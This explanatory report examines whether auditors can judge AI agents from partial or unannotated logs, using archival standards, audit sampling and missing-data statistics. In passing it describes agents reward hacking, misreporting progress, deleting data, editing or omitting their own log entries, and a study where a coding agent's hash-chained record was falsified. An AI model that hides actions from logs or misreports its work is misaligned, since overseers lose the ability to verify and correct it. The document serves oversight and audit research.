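# Can outside auditors interpret unannotated or partial logs of AI systems?

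## What AI logs contain and what a reader needs besides them

A log is a record a computer system keeps of what it did, in order. AI developers keep logs while they train and test a model and while customers use it, and outsiders increasingly have to judge AI systems from them. An outside auditor is a person or organization that checks claims about an AI system without working for its developer or operator. The auditor usually did not watch the system run or write the software that kept the log. The engineers who wrote that software had little reason to record what everyone on their team already knew.

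There are three kinds of AI logs. One is training records, which describe how a model was made. They typically include the run's settings, the versions of the code and data, a curve of the model's error during training, notes of crashes and restarts, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intermediate stages. Some developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards good attempts. These runs produce a very large number of records of those attempts.

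Many evaluation records now come from tests of AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The log of one agent run is called a transcript. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, describes an exercise in which agents built on nine models attempted 71 hacking challenges. The exercise produced 6,390 samples, many with transcripts as long as a novel.

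Deployment records come from real use and contain chatbot conversations and sessions in which an agent worked on someone's files, along with times, account identifiers and safety filter results. They also include the words of people who may not know they are being recorded.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines a log as any record that arises from using an AI system, including prompts, tool outputs, error codes and test scores. This definition excludes most records produced during training, because they don't arise from use.

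### One transcript from start to finish

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a transcript into inputs, execution and outputs. Several pieces of software contribute to the transcript. The benchmark supplies the tasks and their solutions, and the language model produces text. The scaffold gives the model tools, prompts and feedback. The evaluation harness runs the test, records it and grades the result.

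In a hypothetical run, an agent has to repair a software build, the process that turns source code into a working program, and the build fails because the disk is full.

| Stage | Piece of the transcript | In the example | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Task instruction and constraints | "Make the build pass" | Benchmark (in deployment, the user) |
| Inputs | Tool descriptions, prompts, stop conditions | A command line; at most 50 steps | Scaffold |
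| Inputs | System prompt at the level of the model | General rules of conduct | Model provider |
| Execution | Reasoning and comments | "The archive is large and looks unused" | Model |
| Execution | Tool call | A command to delete the archive | Model |
| Execution | Tool result or error message | No error | The tool, through the scaffold |
| Outputs | Final submission | "The build now passes" | Model |
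| Outputs | Grader's input, rubric and decision | The build runs; "pass" | Harness, with the benchmark's criteria |

The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts, and no single party necessarily holds them all. Kirgis and colleagues point out that they are spread across the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider, so working out exactly what the agent saw can take considerable effort. These sources can also overlap, since some benchmarks ship with their own scaffold and some providers build tool calling into the model's interface.

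An AI agent runs in a loop. The model writes a message, often after a chain of thought, which is the reasoning text it writes before it acts or answers. The message triggers a tool call, the tool's result goes into the next round, and the loop continues until a stop condition ends it. A run may take a handful of calls or thousands of steps, sometimes with sub-agents or parallel branches. According to Kirgis and colleagues, intent often appears in the chain of thought before any action reflects it, so an auditor would want that text. Whether the log includes it depends on the model and the setup.

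The outputs are the submission and its grading. Graders make mistakes too. A matching rule can be too strict, and an AI judge can grade the same submission differently each time, so Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision along with the submission. In the example, the grade is "pass", and it would have been the same if the agent had freed the space by clearing temporary files.

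The parts of a log differ as evidence depending on who or what produced them. The closing message comes from the system under audit, and the AI Security Institute lists misreporting of progress among the ways agents with similar scores may differ. A tool call records only what the model requested. The tool's result comes from outside the model, so it is better evidence of what happened, but it covers only what the tool was built to report.

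### A deleted directory

Suppose the auditor receives one entry from that run and nothing else:

```
2026-03-04 10:41:07 | tool_call | bash | rm -rf /srv/archive | exit 0
```

A reader who knows the command line can tell from this entry that at 10:41 the agent ran a command that deletes a directory and everything in it without prompting for confirmation, and that the command finished without an error. To judge whether the agent did anything wrong, the reader needs at least four facts that the entry does not contain.

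An auditor needs an agent's instructions to judge whether it disobeyed. Suppose a log shows an agent deleting an archive under /srv. If the user wrote "clear the archive to make room", the agent obeyed. If the user wrote "leave everything under /srv alone", it broke an explicit prohibition. If the user wrote only "make the build pass", the auditor has to decide what a reasonable user would have meant. Kirgis and colleagues say that an evaluator can sometimes study an agent's capabilities from the execution loop alone, but needs the full instructions and constraints to classify reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the grader by a route the designers did not intend. The relevant instruction may be in a system prompt that only the provider has.

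A reader also needs to know where the command ran. A sandbox is an isolated environment that developers set up so that an agent can do no outside harm. In a sandbox the deletion did no outside harm, although it may still be a bad sign about how the agent would behave elsewhere. On a live server it may have destroyed the only copy of a company's records. The log line can be identical in both cases. It also matters what the agent could tell about its surroundings, because deleting a directory it has good reason to think is fake is different from deleting data it believes are real. Dubois and colleagues recall a safety test, AgentHarm, in which error messages exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark" and so revealed the test to the model, which researchers noticed only later.

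A person may also have approved the deletion. Evidence of approval is often outside the transcript, in a click on a dialogue box, a standing permission in a settings file or a message between two employees. The auditor also needs to know what the person saw when approving. Someone who agreed to "clean up old files" before the agent had named a path may not have agreed to lose the archive.

Finally, the entry may be inaccurate. With the option in this command, "exit 0" appears even if the directory never existed, so the command may have done nothing. The tool may have been a simulation, possibly a faulty one. In one task of a simulated airline service, Kirgis and colleagues found a tool for upgrading the cabin that changed only the price. If the log file was on the machine where the agent had command-line access, the agent might have been able to edit it.

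So the same line fits routine housekeeping, unauthorised destruction of live data, and a command without any effect.

The example also shows the difference between metadata, annotation and context, which people tend to confuse. Metadata are structured facts about a record, such as its time, the model version, the configuration and who wrote it. The timestamp and tool name in the entry are metadata. Annotation is explanation that someone adds to a log, such as labels, event types or notes on what an entry means. A tag reading "destructive, unapproved" would be an annotation, and it could be wrong. Context is whatever a reader needs beyond the entry itself to know what it means, and metadata and annotations are two ways of supplying it. *Information Preparation to Enable Long-Term Use* (2024), a guide from the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS), a standards body of the world's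 space agencies, uses "additional information" instead of "metadata", which it describes as too unspecific and a cause of confusion.

Readers may need a lot of context to interpret a log. For agent logs, Dubois and colleagues list the design of the task and its scoring, the model's settings and token limit (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), the scaffold and its sub-agents, the available tools, and the prompts and error messages the agent received. For chatbot logs, they list the interface, the system prompt, the safety filters, the conversation history at each turn, and whether users knew they were being recorded. Their worked example is 40 hacking challenges, each run ten times. To make those 400 samples interpretable, they state, among other things, that scoring depended on a correct answer, with unlimited submissions, that each attempt could use up to 2.5 million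 tokens, and that nobody explicitly told the agents they were being evaluated.

### Four ways a log becomes partial

A partial log is missing entries or fields within entries, sometimes because the software never recorded them. For example, a harness may store every message and tool call but take no snapshot of the disk, which leaves no record of what an archive on it contained. Kirgis and colleagues say the most common obstacle to log analysis is missing context, meaning instructions, actions or outcomes.

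Other entries existed but were lost because a process crashed before saving them, a retention period ran out or a later run overwrote the file. In redaction, the holder deliberately removes customers' names, trade secrets or dangerous technical detail before handing the log over. A careful redactor marks each removal so that the reader at least knows where the gaps are.

The last cause is selection, where someone chooses which records to pass on. The reason can be innocent. For their demonstration, Dubois and colleagues filtered out empty and incomplete runs and kept 1,247 transcripts, which was sensible for their purpose. But an auditor who wanted to know whether agents ever wrecked their own environment might want the runs that were removed. When the party choosing the records has an interest in what readers conclude, the practice is selective disclosure.

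These gaps can look alike in a log, where entry 212 might follow entry 208 without explanation. The cause determines what an auditor can do next. An auditor can request records that nobody selected, negotiate access to redacted text, and look for lost entries in a backup, but cannot recover an entry that no software wrote.

### Three questions to ask of any log

An auditor reading a log has to find out whether the recorded events happened, whether the log records every relevant event, and what the entries mean.

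A log entry can be false because the software wrote something false or because someone changed the entry later. A log has integrity if nobody has altered its recorded entries. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, can reveal later changes if the auditor has a trustworthy copy of the original checksum, but it can't reveal that an entry was false from the start. To check for that, the auditor can compare the log with an independent record of the same events, written by something the audited system does not control, such as a storage company's own list of deletions.

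A log is complete if it records every relevant event. Integrity does not guarantee completeness, since a log that nobody has altered may still omit the period that matters. Even a complete and unaltered log may be hard to interpret. In the build repair example, the auditor would have to guess whether the server was live or a sandbox if nothing in the log identified it.

Some claims are undecidable, meaning that the available records neither support nor contradict them. For example, the claim "The agent knew that the archive was the only copy" is undecidable if the log lacks the chain of thought and no other entry bears on what the agent had read. The auditor should then report that the records do not settle the matter, which is a weaker finding than that the agent did not know.

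### The archivists' standard

Archivists have long worked on the problem of readers who cannot ask the author. According to a Dublin Core summary, space agencies took it up in the early 1990s because data from space missions have to stay usable for a long time. Their work led to an international standard, ISO 14721, *Reference model for an open archival information system (OAIS)*, whose third edition appeared in March 2025.

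Its key requirement is that archived information be "independently understandable" to a "designated community", an identified group of readers. The second edition (CCSDS, 2012) uses the term for information complete enough for that community to interpret, understand and use it "without having to resort to special resources not widely available, including named individuals". An AI log, however long, fails this requirement if the auditor has to ask the engineer who built the scaffold whether the command line was real.

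In the draft of the third edition, CCSDS (2020) kept that phrase and added "preservation objectives", which are specific aims that a reader can achieve with the material, with a way to measure success. One example is processing a dataset and comparing the output with one generated earlier. According to ISO, these objectives make independent understandability more consistently testable. In an equivalent test for AI logs, an examiner would give the records to a competent auditor who has never spoken to the developer, ask whether the agent had permission to delete the archive, and compare the answer with one already established by other means.

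The draft also lists the kinds of information that must accompany the data, and these correspond fairly well to the auditor's questions. Two of them help establish what the data mean. "Representation information" explains how to read the data. For a table of coordinates, a reader must learn that the bits encode characters, that the characters form numbers, and that the numbers are latitudes and longitudes in degrees. "Context information" covers why the data exist and how they relate to other data. "Provenance information" (origin, changes, custody) and "fixity information" (safeguards against undocumented alteration) help establish integrity. The draft is less helpful on completeness. CCSDS requires a collection to come with a description of the criteria and process behind it, which should show how the contents were selected but cannot reveal events that no software recorded.

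The standard has two weaknesses as a test for audits. The first is that the archive defines its own community, a task that a note by the Digital Preservation Coalition lists among an archive's six mandatory responsibilities. An AI developer could name its own engineers as the community, and logs that nobody else can read would pass. For an audit, the community has to be outside auditors with a stated level of knowledge, because a researcher who reads transcripts every day needs far less explanation than a financial regulator does. The second weakness is that a log can be understandable and still be false, as when a well-documented log records a deletion that never took place.

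Data need more explanation as software and users' unspoken knowledge change. CCSDS observes that each team on a project knows things the next team may not, so it wants the additional information collected throughout the project, especially when one team hands over to another. For AI logs, this means that much of the context an auditor will want has to be recorded while the people who ran the system still remember it.

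## What an incomplete log can and cannot prove

Explaining a log's entries makes them readable but doesn't recover events that have no entry. An auditor who suspects gaps has to work out which claims the surviving records can still settle. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) shows formally that one authentic entry recording a violation can refute a claim of the form "every action met the policy", but a log that might have gaps cannot establish such a claim without some other record. A single violation or missing entry is less decisive for claims about rates, such as "about 1% of runs contain a violation", and auditors can use the statistics of missing data to assess how much the gaps matter.

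### What a claim has to specify

The paper's example is a firm whose AI agent reads the documents in one folder, summarizes them and emails them to people. The firm says "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check this claim as stated, because the firm hasn't said which period the claim covers, what counts as approval or where the approvals are recorded.

Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable if it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the required records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict from those records. The auditor must be able to obtain the records, and both sides must agree on all this before anyone reaches a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable under this definition because it leaves out these details. The definition adapts a step from professional assurance work, where a practitioner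 checks that the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable before accepting the job.

The firm's statement can pass if the firm rewrites it to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3. P-7 requires each such email to fall within a grant, a permission issued by the firm's authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash (a kind of checksum), and a signed-in person must have approved the grant before the email was sent. This claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch of documents for the same recipient.

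An auditor can reach three verdicts on a claim that a system followed a policy. The records contradict the claim if they show that at least one authentic action within its scope broke the policy. If the violation is a missing item, such as a grant, the record where it should appear must be complete for the relevant period. The records support the claim if there is evidence that they include every action in scope and that each action followed the policy. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

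Auditors need the third verdict even for a single action. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper that Zhao co-wrote, considers rules such as "this tool requires prior user approval". If the logging software has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log, however many events it holds, whether the agent complied.

### Two histories, one log

The central proof compares two possible histories. In the first, the agent sent two emails in March, *a* and *b*, both with valid grants, and its log lists both. In the second, the agent also sent *c*, without a grant, and left it out of the log. The two logs are identical, so any rule that uses only the agent's log must return the same verdict in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a rule that never errs has to return "undecidable".

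The argument holds for a log of any length. A log of 10,000 approved emails has a twin history with 10,001 emails, one of them unapproved and unlogged. In general, if someone could add a violating action to the history without changing any independent record that the rule uses, the rule can never return "supported". The same reasoning applies to approvals. If only the agent records that a person approved an email, there is a twin history in which nobody approved it and the agent wrote the same entry.

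An auditor needs much less of the agent's log to refute a claim than to prove it. Suppose the records show that the agent sent an email, and a complete log of grants has no grant for it. Every history that fits these records then contains a violation, whatever other emails the agent sent. The auditor can report "contradicted" even if most of the agent's log is missing. But the absence of a grant counts against the firm only if the log of grants is complete.

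### The email claim in five states of evidence

Zhao and colleagues examine the March claim in five situations, using three records. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server logs grants, and the mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, logs deliveries.

In State A the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any address and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do but not what it sent, so the auditor cannot determine whether the claim is true.

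In State B, the three logs match for one email. The agent's log identifies a grant, and the server logged a user's approval of that grant at 10:02:11 for the same recipient and attachment. The gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15 with a matching hash. This email therefore met P-7. To prove the March claim, an auditor still needs the same match for every other delivery.

State C concerns an email to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface but no reference to a grant. The gateway logged the delivery, and the server's log, which is complete for the period, has no grant that covers it. This email alone contradicts the March claim. P-7 requires a grant, and a click in the agent's own interface isn't one. The finding is limited to the missing grant, though, and the user may well have meant to send the email.

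In State D the agent's log again lists no grant, but this time a storage migration has destroyed the server's log for that hour. A grant may have existed, so the verdict on this email is "undecidable", and reporting a violation would be a mistake. Zhao and colleagues would have the auditor report the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

In State E, the agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails, but the gateway lists four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it doesn't log, the logging software may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for the fourth email, but the auditor cannot call it a violation by the agent until another record shows who sent it.

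These records are constructed teaching examples, and no agent produced them. This work does not test whether real auditors applying the method to real logs would reach the right verdicts.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records and may leave actions out but never records an action that did not happen. They also assume that independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. Finally, they assume that an approval under a signed-in account came from the account's holder.

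These assumptions matter more for refutation than for the impossibility result. If agents can also invent entries, or if gateways make mistakes, more histories fit the same records and "supported" becomes even harder to reach. But if the server had failed to log a grant it issued, State C would no longer contradict the claim. The impossibility result depends on the premise that the party could have left an action out, so it doesn't apply to an agent whose every action must pass through a recorder it doesn't control.

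In the example, the firm's identity team exports the log of grants and its IT department exports the gateway's log. Both are independent of the team that runs the agent, but all three records still come from the firm, which matters to an outside auditor who doubts the firm as a whole. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of US public companies, restates a rule for a related problem in its *Release No. 2025-004* (2025). When a company gives its auditor electronic information from an outside source, the auditor must evaluate whether that information is reliable, which includes learning where it came from and how the company received, kept and processed it.

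### Why a valid signature does not make a log complete

State E matters most in practice because developers often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails. Most of these logs use a hash chain, where each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. If someone later edits entry 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 41. A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for the entries.

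Whoever controls the storage of a hash chain can edit an entry and recompute all the later hashes, a weakness that *AuditWeave* (2026) acknowledges in its own system. If the operator regularly gives the latest hash to an outside party, that party can detect a rewritten chain.

Omission at the time of writing is harder to detect. If the software never writes an entry for the unapproved email, entry 41 contains the hash of entry 40, so the chain is valid and the outside party's copy matches. Both of the histories above are therefore compatible with a perfectly sealed log, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that no amount of sealing can justify "supported". *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

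In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record that aider, a coding agent, writes of its own activity, and then made aider falsify that record. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified the falsified record in all 28 runs.

A log can omit events even when nobody means to hide them. In the same project, Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, as released. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per turn. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or one other, the records of 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model lacked tool calls that the model had made. Each of those records looked complete and orderly, and the researchers noticed the gaps only because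 they had kept a second record outside the harness.

Numbering log entries can reveal some omissions. *HANSARD* (2026) describes a design in which separate monitoring components watch an agent's model calls, tool calls, messages to other agents, memory writes and delegations, and number the entries in each channel. If the numbers in a channel jump from 208 to 212, an auditor can tell that three entries are missing. This method cannot reveal actions taken through an unmonitored channel, because those actions are never numbered.

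### Tracing events into the log

Auditors test whether a log is complete by starting from a separate record. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on audit sampling, explains that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To look for sales that a company never booked, the auditor can pick shipping documents and check that each shipment appears in the accounts. For the email agent, the auditor would pick deliveries from the gateway's log and look for each one in the agent's log. Picking entries from the agent's log and looking for them in the gateway's log tests whether the logged emails went out.

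An auditor can check a log's coverage with a small random sample. Suppose the gateway lists 10,000 emails and the auditor draws 59 at random. If the agent's log contained only 95% of the emails, the chance of finding all 59 in it would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.85%. With lower coverage, the chance would be smaller. So if all 59 turn up, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the log covers at least 95% of the emails the gateway recorded. This is the smallest sample that supports that claim, since with 58 emails the chance would be 5.1%. Showing 99% coverage with the same confidence takes a sample of 299 emails, all of which must appear in the log.

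This result only supports a claim about the share of emails that are in the log. A log with 95% coverage could still lack 500 of the 10,000 emails. If it lacks only the unapproved email, a sample of 59 has a 0.6% chance of including that email. One sampled email that is missing from the log is enough to disprove the claim that the log is complete, but the auditor has to match all 10,000 to support it.

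That is often feasible with electronic records. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger, outside the harness, of all traffic between the harness and the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They then compared it with the harness's own record in both directions. For one set of 84 runs, they fixed the comparison rules before any record existed. The comparison found 64 of the 66 alterations they had planted, and the check for invented or rewritten entries raised no alarms on the 84 clean records.

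An independent record has limits too. In this experiment, the last tool output of a run never went back to the model, so the ledger held only the exit code of the process that produced it. One of the two missed alterations was to such an output. The ledger also proves little if the operator is willing to rewrite it. To check for rewriting, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls and found them identical to the ledger's. An independent record also covers only what the second writer could observe. If the agent uploads a file through a web form, for example, the mail gateway has no record of it.

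### How much 700 missing runs can hide

Sometimes there is no second record, and the auditor has only some of the runs. Suppose a developer has tested an agent 1,000 times and discloses 300 transcripts, 3 of which contain a violation. The violation rate is 1% in the disclosed transcripts, but it could be higher across all 1,000 runs because the developer may have had reasons to withhold the worst ones.

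If the auditor knows nothing about how the developer chose the 300, the answer is a range. At one extreme none of the other 700 runs contains a violation, and the rate is 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. At the other extreme all of them do, and the rate is 703 in 1,000, or 70.3%. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives the general formula, which for this example is:

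overall rate = (rate among disclosed runs × share disclosed) + (rate among missing runs × share missing)

= (0.01 × 0.3) + (*x* × 0.7), where *x* can be anything from 0 to 1.

The width of the range always equals the share of missing records, here 70 percentage points. Economists call a quantity partially identified if the data and assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value. The econometrician Manski has worked on such ranges since the late 1980s.

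Suppose instead that the auditor drew the 300 runs at random. The best estimate is then 1%, and the standard exact method for proportions gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 2.9%. The upper limit is 2.9% rather than 70.3%, from the same 300 transcripts, only because the auditor knows how they were selected.

More transcripts would not fix this. Suppose the developer had run 10,000 tests and disclosed 3,000, with 30 violations. If those 3,000 were a random sample, the estimated violation rate would now be about 0.7% to 1.4%. If auditors didn't know how the developer selected them, the range would still be 0.3% to 70.3%. Manski distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as data accumulate, from identification problems, which call for better data.

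*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) shows when an analyst may ignore the reason that data are missing. Three categories grew out of that paper, described in the textbook page *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, and all three can occur in AI logs. Transcripts are missing completely at random if every run had the same chance of being lost, as when the log is a random sample of runs. They are missing at random, a weaker condition, if the chance is equal only within groups that the auditor can identify. For example, a storage fault may destroy long transcripts more often than short ones. An auditor who knows the length of all 1,000 runs can then estimate a rate for each length and weight it by the number of runs of that length. Transcripts are missing not at random if, even within those groups, the chance depends on what they contain, as when someone withholds runs because they look bad.

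Many analysts assume that data are missing at random because this gives them a single number. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) points out that they cannot test this assumption with the disclosed data, because the test requires the missing values. Manski thinks the assumption is rarely credible when researchers merely observe a population. It is even less credible when a developer picks which of its transcripts to disclose.

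An auditor can often defend something between total ignorance and random selection. The table shows what four different assumptions do to the same example.

| Assumption about the 700 missing runs | Violation rate among all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% to 70.3% |
| A disk failure destroyed 600 regardless of content, and the developer withheld 100 | About 0.8% to 25.8%, before sampling error |
| At most 5% of them contain a violation | 0.3% to 3.8% |
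| The auditor drew the 300 disclosed runs at random | About 1% (95% interval 0.2% to 2.9%) |

The disk failure case follows the approach of *Using Missing Types*, which treats missing records separately according to why they are missing. If the failure had nothing to do with content, the 400 surviving runs are in effect a random sample of the 1,000, and they contain between 3 and 103 violations. It is therefore useful to find out why each record is missing. The third assumption produces a much narrower range, but the auditor would need a good argument for the 5%. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that stronger assumptions give sharper but less credible conclusions.

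Some statisticians have found ranges of this kind too wide to be worth reporting. William Cochran considered using them for surveys in the 1950s but later dropped the idea for that reason, according to both Manski and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). In an audit, though, a wide range can still rule out some claims. If the developer claimed that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 contains a violation, the three known cases would contradict it, whatever the other 700 runs contain. The auditor could not yet confirm or reject a claim that the rate is below 5%. If no further violations turned up, the developer would have to release another 653 transcripts before the upper limit fell to 5%.

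### How financial auditors manage with incomplete evidence

A working auditor could reply that auditors always work with incomplete evidence. The proof above requires a rule that never errs, and no profession works to that standard. Financial auditors deal with incomplete evidence through materiality and sampling, but Zhao and colleagues say they leave both aside.

Auditors can tolerate errors that are not material, meaning too small to mislead readers of the accounts, and they set the limit in advance. *AS 2315* gives the example of a balance of $1 million with a tolerable misstatement of $50,000. If the total error estimated from a suitable sample is about $10,000, the auditor can be reasonably confident that the true error is below the limit. For tests of internal controls, such as required approvals, the limit is a rate of deviation. An auditor who relies heavily on the control might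 set the limit at 5% of cases or lower.

An auditor who samples data accepts a known risk of error. *AS 2315* justifies this by weighing the cost of examining all the data against the harm that a wrong conclusion could do. If those factors don't justify the uncertainty, the auditor has to examine everything.

These two ideas make the email claim much easier to support. If an auditor picks 59 deliveries at random from the gateway's log and finds a valid grant for every one, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of external emails with attachments had a valid grant. This is weaker than claiming that every such email had one, but it is enough for many purposes.

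But the method requires someone to set a tolerable rate, and for some agent behaviour no rate above zero may be acceptable. Errors in a balance add up and can partly cancel out, whereas one leaked customer file does harm no matter how many emails were sent properly. Under *AS 2315*, financial auditors should individually examine any item for which sampling risk isn't justified. An auditor of agents could do the same with every deletion on a live server, for example.

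The auditor also has to control the selection. *AS 2315* requires that every item have an opportunity to be selected, which rules out treating a developer's chosen transcripts as a sample. When supporting documents are missing, *AS 2315* has the auditor suppose that all the unexamined items are wrong, and pursue them only if that would change the conclusion. In that case, the auditor should look for other evidence and consider what the gap implies about management's honesty. The AUASB, the Australian standard-setter, counts an item as a deviation if the auditor cannot test it by any suitable procedure.

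This rule is compatible with State D, where a missing log made the verdict undecidable, because the two rules serve different purposes. Zhao and colleagues ask whether the agent broke the policy, and a lost log cannot show that it did. The financial auditor asks whether the control is reliable enough to depend on, so it is prudent to assume the worst about missing items, which means taking the upper end of Manski's range. With 700 of 1,000 runs missing, the upper end is 70.3%, far above any sensible tolerable rate, so the auditor cannot rely on the developer's agent even though the developer hasn't been caught in a violation.

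Finally, sampling requires a trustworthy list of runs. In the example, the developer supplied the figure of 1,000 runs. If there were 2,000, the auditor would learn nothing about the unreported runs from even a perfectly random sample of the reported ones, and would need another record, such as the computing provider's bills, to discover that they existed.

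## What happens when the log's owner chooses what to show

The developer in the last section disclosed 300 of its 1,000 transcripts, and the auditor could only put the violation rate between 0.3% and 70.3%. That range doesn't account for the developer's desire to look good, which the auditor knows about. Economists have studied what readers can infer when an owner with this preference withholds information. Under ideal conditions, readers can infer almost everything, but AI logs rarely meet those conditions.

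### Why silence can give an owner away

Grossman's (1981) paper on warranties and Milgrom's (1981) *Good News and Bad News* contain a result that economists call unravelling. Suppose five developers have run the same safety test, with pass rates of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Each can publish its true rate or say nothing. Customers know that all five have a result.

1. If nobody publishes, customers assume that every developer is average, at 70%. The developers with 80% and 90% would look better if they published, so they do.
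2. Customers now know that the silent developers have 50%, 60% and 70%, which averages 60%. The developer with 70% gains by publishing.
3. The remaining two average 55%, so the developer with 60% publishes too.
4. Only the developer with 50% is still silent, and customers know its rate as surely as if it had published.

In Milgrom's model, a salesman discloses product information without a regulator forcing him to, because buyers expect anything he withholds to be unfavourable.

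For this to work, customers must know that the results exist, be able to check that a published result is genuine, and assume that unpublished results are bad. Publishing must also cost the developer nothing, and the developer and customers must agree on which results are good.

Any of these conditions can fail for AI logs. A developer may withhold excellent transcripts because they contain customers' messages or trade secrets, so its silence doesn't mean the transcripts are bad. Readers who lack context may mistake a harmless deletion for sabotage, which gives even a careful developer a reason to withhold logs. Outsiders also often don't know which tests a developer has run.

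### When the owner may have nothing to show

Dye (1985) modeled the last of these problems in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. He tried to explain why managers withhold even forecasts whose release would move the firm's share price without changing its future earnings. In his model, a manager may have no information to release, and investors can't tell such a manager from one who is hiding something.

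Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and half of all owners have no evidence of theirs. An owner who has evidence discloses it only if it shows higher quality than readers expect of a silent owner. That expected quality is therefore the threshold, *t*, below which owners with evidence stay silent.

The silent owners include everyone without evidence, who make up half of all owners and have an average quality of ½. They also include the owners who are hiding something, who make up *t*/2 of all owners and have an average quality of *t*/2. The average over both groups has to equal *t*:

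(½ × ½ + *t*/2 × *t*/2) / (½ + *t*/2) = *t*

This simplifies to *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, so *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Owners whose evidence shows a quality below 0.41 stay silent, and unravelling stops there. They make up about 21% of all owners, and another 50% are silent because they have no evidence, so roughly 29% of the silent owners are withholding evidence.

Readers in this model estimate the quality of silent owners correctly on average, at 0.41. But they give the same estimate to a silent owner that knows its quality is 0.05 as to one that never ran a test.

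Fewer owners benefit from the excuse as it becomes less plausible. If only 10% of owners lack evidence, the threshold is about 0.24 by the same calculation, and if only 1% do, it is about 0.09. An auditor therefore learns more from a developer's refusal to show transcripts if the auditor can establish, for example from computing bills, that the developer ran the test and kept them. A legal duty to keep the records would have a similar effect.

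### Whether readers are sceptical enough

Unlike the readers in Dye's model, real people may not draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple laboratory game. A sender had private information and chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act with or without it.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and these expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback.

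In the example of the five developers, if customers kept assuming that any developer that published nothing was average, at 70%, they would overrate the developers with 50% and 60% by 20 and 10 points. Those two developers would therefore have no reason to publish.

Auditors seldom get the feedback that would teach them to be more sceptical, because they usually never see the withheld transcripts. But scepticism is part of an auditor's job, and the players in the laboratory game weren't trained in it. The experiment is therefore probably a better guide to how customers, journalists and legislators read the transcripts a developer chooses to publish than to how auditors read them. A VoxEU column on this research concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what a failure to disclose means.

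### The best of ten

In the cases so far, each owner had one piece of evidence to show or hide. The owner of a log usually has many transcripts and can choose which ones to show.

Suppose a developer runs an agent ten times, and the quality of each run is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A run scores 0.5 on average. The ten scores divide the interval from 0 to 1 into eleven gaps, which are equal on average, so the best run is expected to score 10/11, or about 0.91. If the developer publishes only the unaltered transcript of that run, a reader who assumes it is typical will think the agent is excellent. A critic with access to the same ten runs could publish the unaltered transcript of the worst run, which is expected to score 1/11, or about 0.09.

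With a bigger pool the effect grows. The best of 100 runs averages 0.99.

A reader who knows that the transcript is the best of ten can correct for the selection. A score of 0.91 is then unremarkable, since an ordinary agent would produce it as the best of ten runs. A best score of only 0.6 would be worrying, because the chance that ten runs by an ordinary agent all score 0.6 or less is 0.6¹⁰, about 0.6%.

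### Private tests on a public leaderboard

A dispute over Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, concerns this kind of selection. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates players' strengths from who beat whom.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested several unreleased variants of a model on the site and could then choose to publish only one variant's score. They collected a sample of the site's matchups from January to March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta, before its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included its tests on a separate leaderboard for vision models.

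The statistical problem is the same as with the ten transcripts. A variant's score reflects its real strength plus some luck, because it rests on a limited number of votes. If a company tests *N* variants and keeps the highest score, the expected result is higher than for a single submission:

E[max(score₁, …, score_N)] > E[score_k]

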